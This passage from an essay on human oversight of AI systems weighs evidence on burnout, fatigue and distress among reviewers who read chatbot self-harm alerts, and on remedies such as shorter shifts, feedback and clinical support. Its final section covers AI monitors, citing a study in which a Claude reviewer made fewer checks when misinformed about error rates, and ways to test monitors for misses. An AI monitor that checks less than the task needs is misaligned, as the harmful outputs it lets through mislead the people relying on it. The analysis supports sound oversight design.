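Crisis helplines are a closer comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. *Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders* (Lee-Cheong, Alaverdashvili and colleagues, 2025) found relatively high burnout among 136 Canadian responders, with worse results among younger, less experienced and overnight staff. But the survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and staff from only 22 of the 72 invited centres took part. The paper also cites a British study in which responders were less emotionally exhausted than the general population. Many responders get satisfaction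 from helping callers, but a chatbot company's reviewer, who only reads the conversation and approves a notice, may get less.

### Responsibility without control

Reviewers may also feel responsible for outcomes they cannot control. A reviewer can approve an alert to a user's sister, but cannot make her read it or respond well. Lee-Cheong and colleagues note that helpline responders often never learn what happened to a caller, which can leave them frustrated and disillusioned.

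Even good reviewers will make serious mistakes. In the example of the chatbot with a million users, each of the 63 reviewers would wrongly dismiss about one person at serious risk every week. Most reviewers would never find out which cases they got wrong. If someone died, the reviewer who had closed the case could also take the blame for a system someone else designed.

### What protects overseers

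Shorter shifts have the best support as a remedy for fatigue. Mackworth found that people detected more when they had shorter sessions, breaks and feedback. A later study of simulated sentry duty recommended limiting soldiers' shifts to an hour. Breaks are less likely to help if reviewers relax their standards over months, as the programmers may have done.

Rotation has less direct evidence. Yu and colleagues suggest it for code review, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between work with AI and the same work without it, but neither tested the idea. Rotating people away from disturbing material has indirect support. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw such material daily were more distressed than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly were no more distressed than those who saw it less often.

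Automated sorting can reduce fatigue while increasing distress. In the million-user example, software raises the share of people at serious risk from 0.15% of all users to 12% of the cases that reviewers read. Reviewers should miss fewer of these cases because they are less rare, but nearly everything they read will concern self-harm. Some studies found that blurring images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making their work less efficient, but a company can't blur a suicidal message that a reviewer has to understand.

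Feedback can also reduce the misses that occur when targets are rare. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share in the practice images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer cancers when 50% of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were, but they also raised more false alarms. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a miss is considerably worse than a false alarm.

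The evidence for clinical support is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 40% of moderators thought the company's wellbeing service had improved their mental health. Moderators who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but not significantly less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure, so an employer should at least keep counselling records away from managers.

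*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, gave them paid time for resilience training. Symptoms of secondary trauma did not rise significantly, but burnout became slightly worse. The researchers work for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group. Only 131 moderators had results from the last stage, so those who coped badly may have left.

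No comparable trial has tested giving overseers the authority to stop the system, although research on other jobs links high demands and low control to depression. This authority could ease moral strain if overseers can use it without being punished. A radiologist with this authority could suspend a tool after a run of errors instead of correcting each one. For a chatbot reviewer, stopping the system might mean pausing a conversation, which could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Telling reviewers what happened after an alert might help more, but the company would have to find out.

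### Leaving the monitoring to AI

AI could take over the monitoring that tires and distresses people. It does not get sleepy after half an hour and can read every conversation, but it can still check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that reviewed AI-written drafts by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. With one lookup it caught 32% of the planted errors, and with nine it caught them all. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Insufficient checking is easier to fix in software than in a person, because a company can require nine lookups every time.

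Someone still has to find the errors the monitor misses. Parasuraman's participants had this job and did it badly when they had other work. A good monitor also makes the remaining errors rarer. If an AI system errs in one output in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, a person who checks what gets through is looking for about one error in 1,000 outputs.

Random checks of unflagged conversations do not require constant watching, but they take a lot of labour. In the million-user example, a reviewer would have to check about 6,600 unflagged users, on average, to find one at-risk person the software had missed. At ten minutes per user, that would take 1,100 hours, or about 37 weeks at 30 hours a week.

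Testing the monitor on conversations with known answers would take much less work. Staff could write or simulate conversations with people at risk, run them through the monitor and count how many it flags. Looking for failures among many relevant cases suits human attention better than waiting for a rare event. The results depend on how realistic the conversations are, however, and the people the monitor misses may be those whose distress the test writers did not think to imitate.
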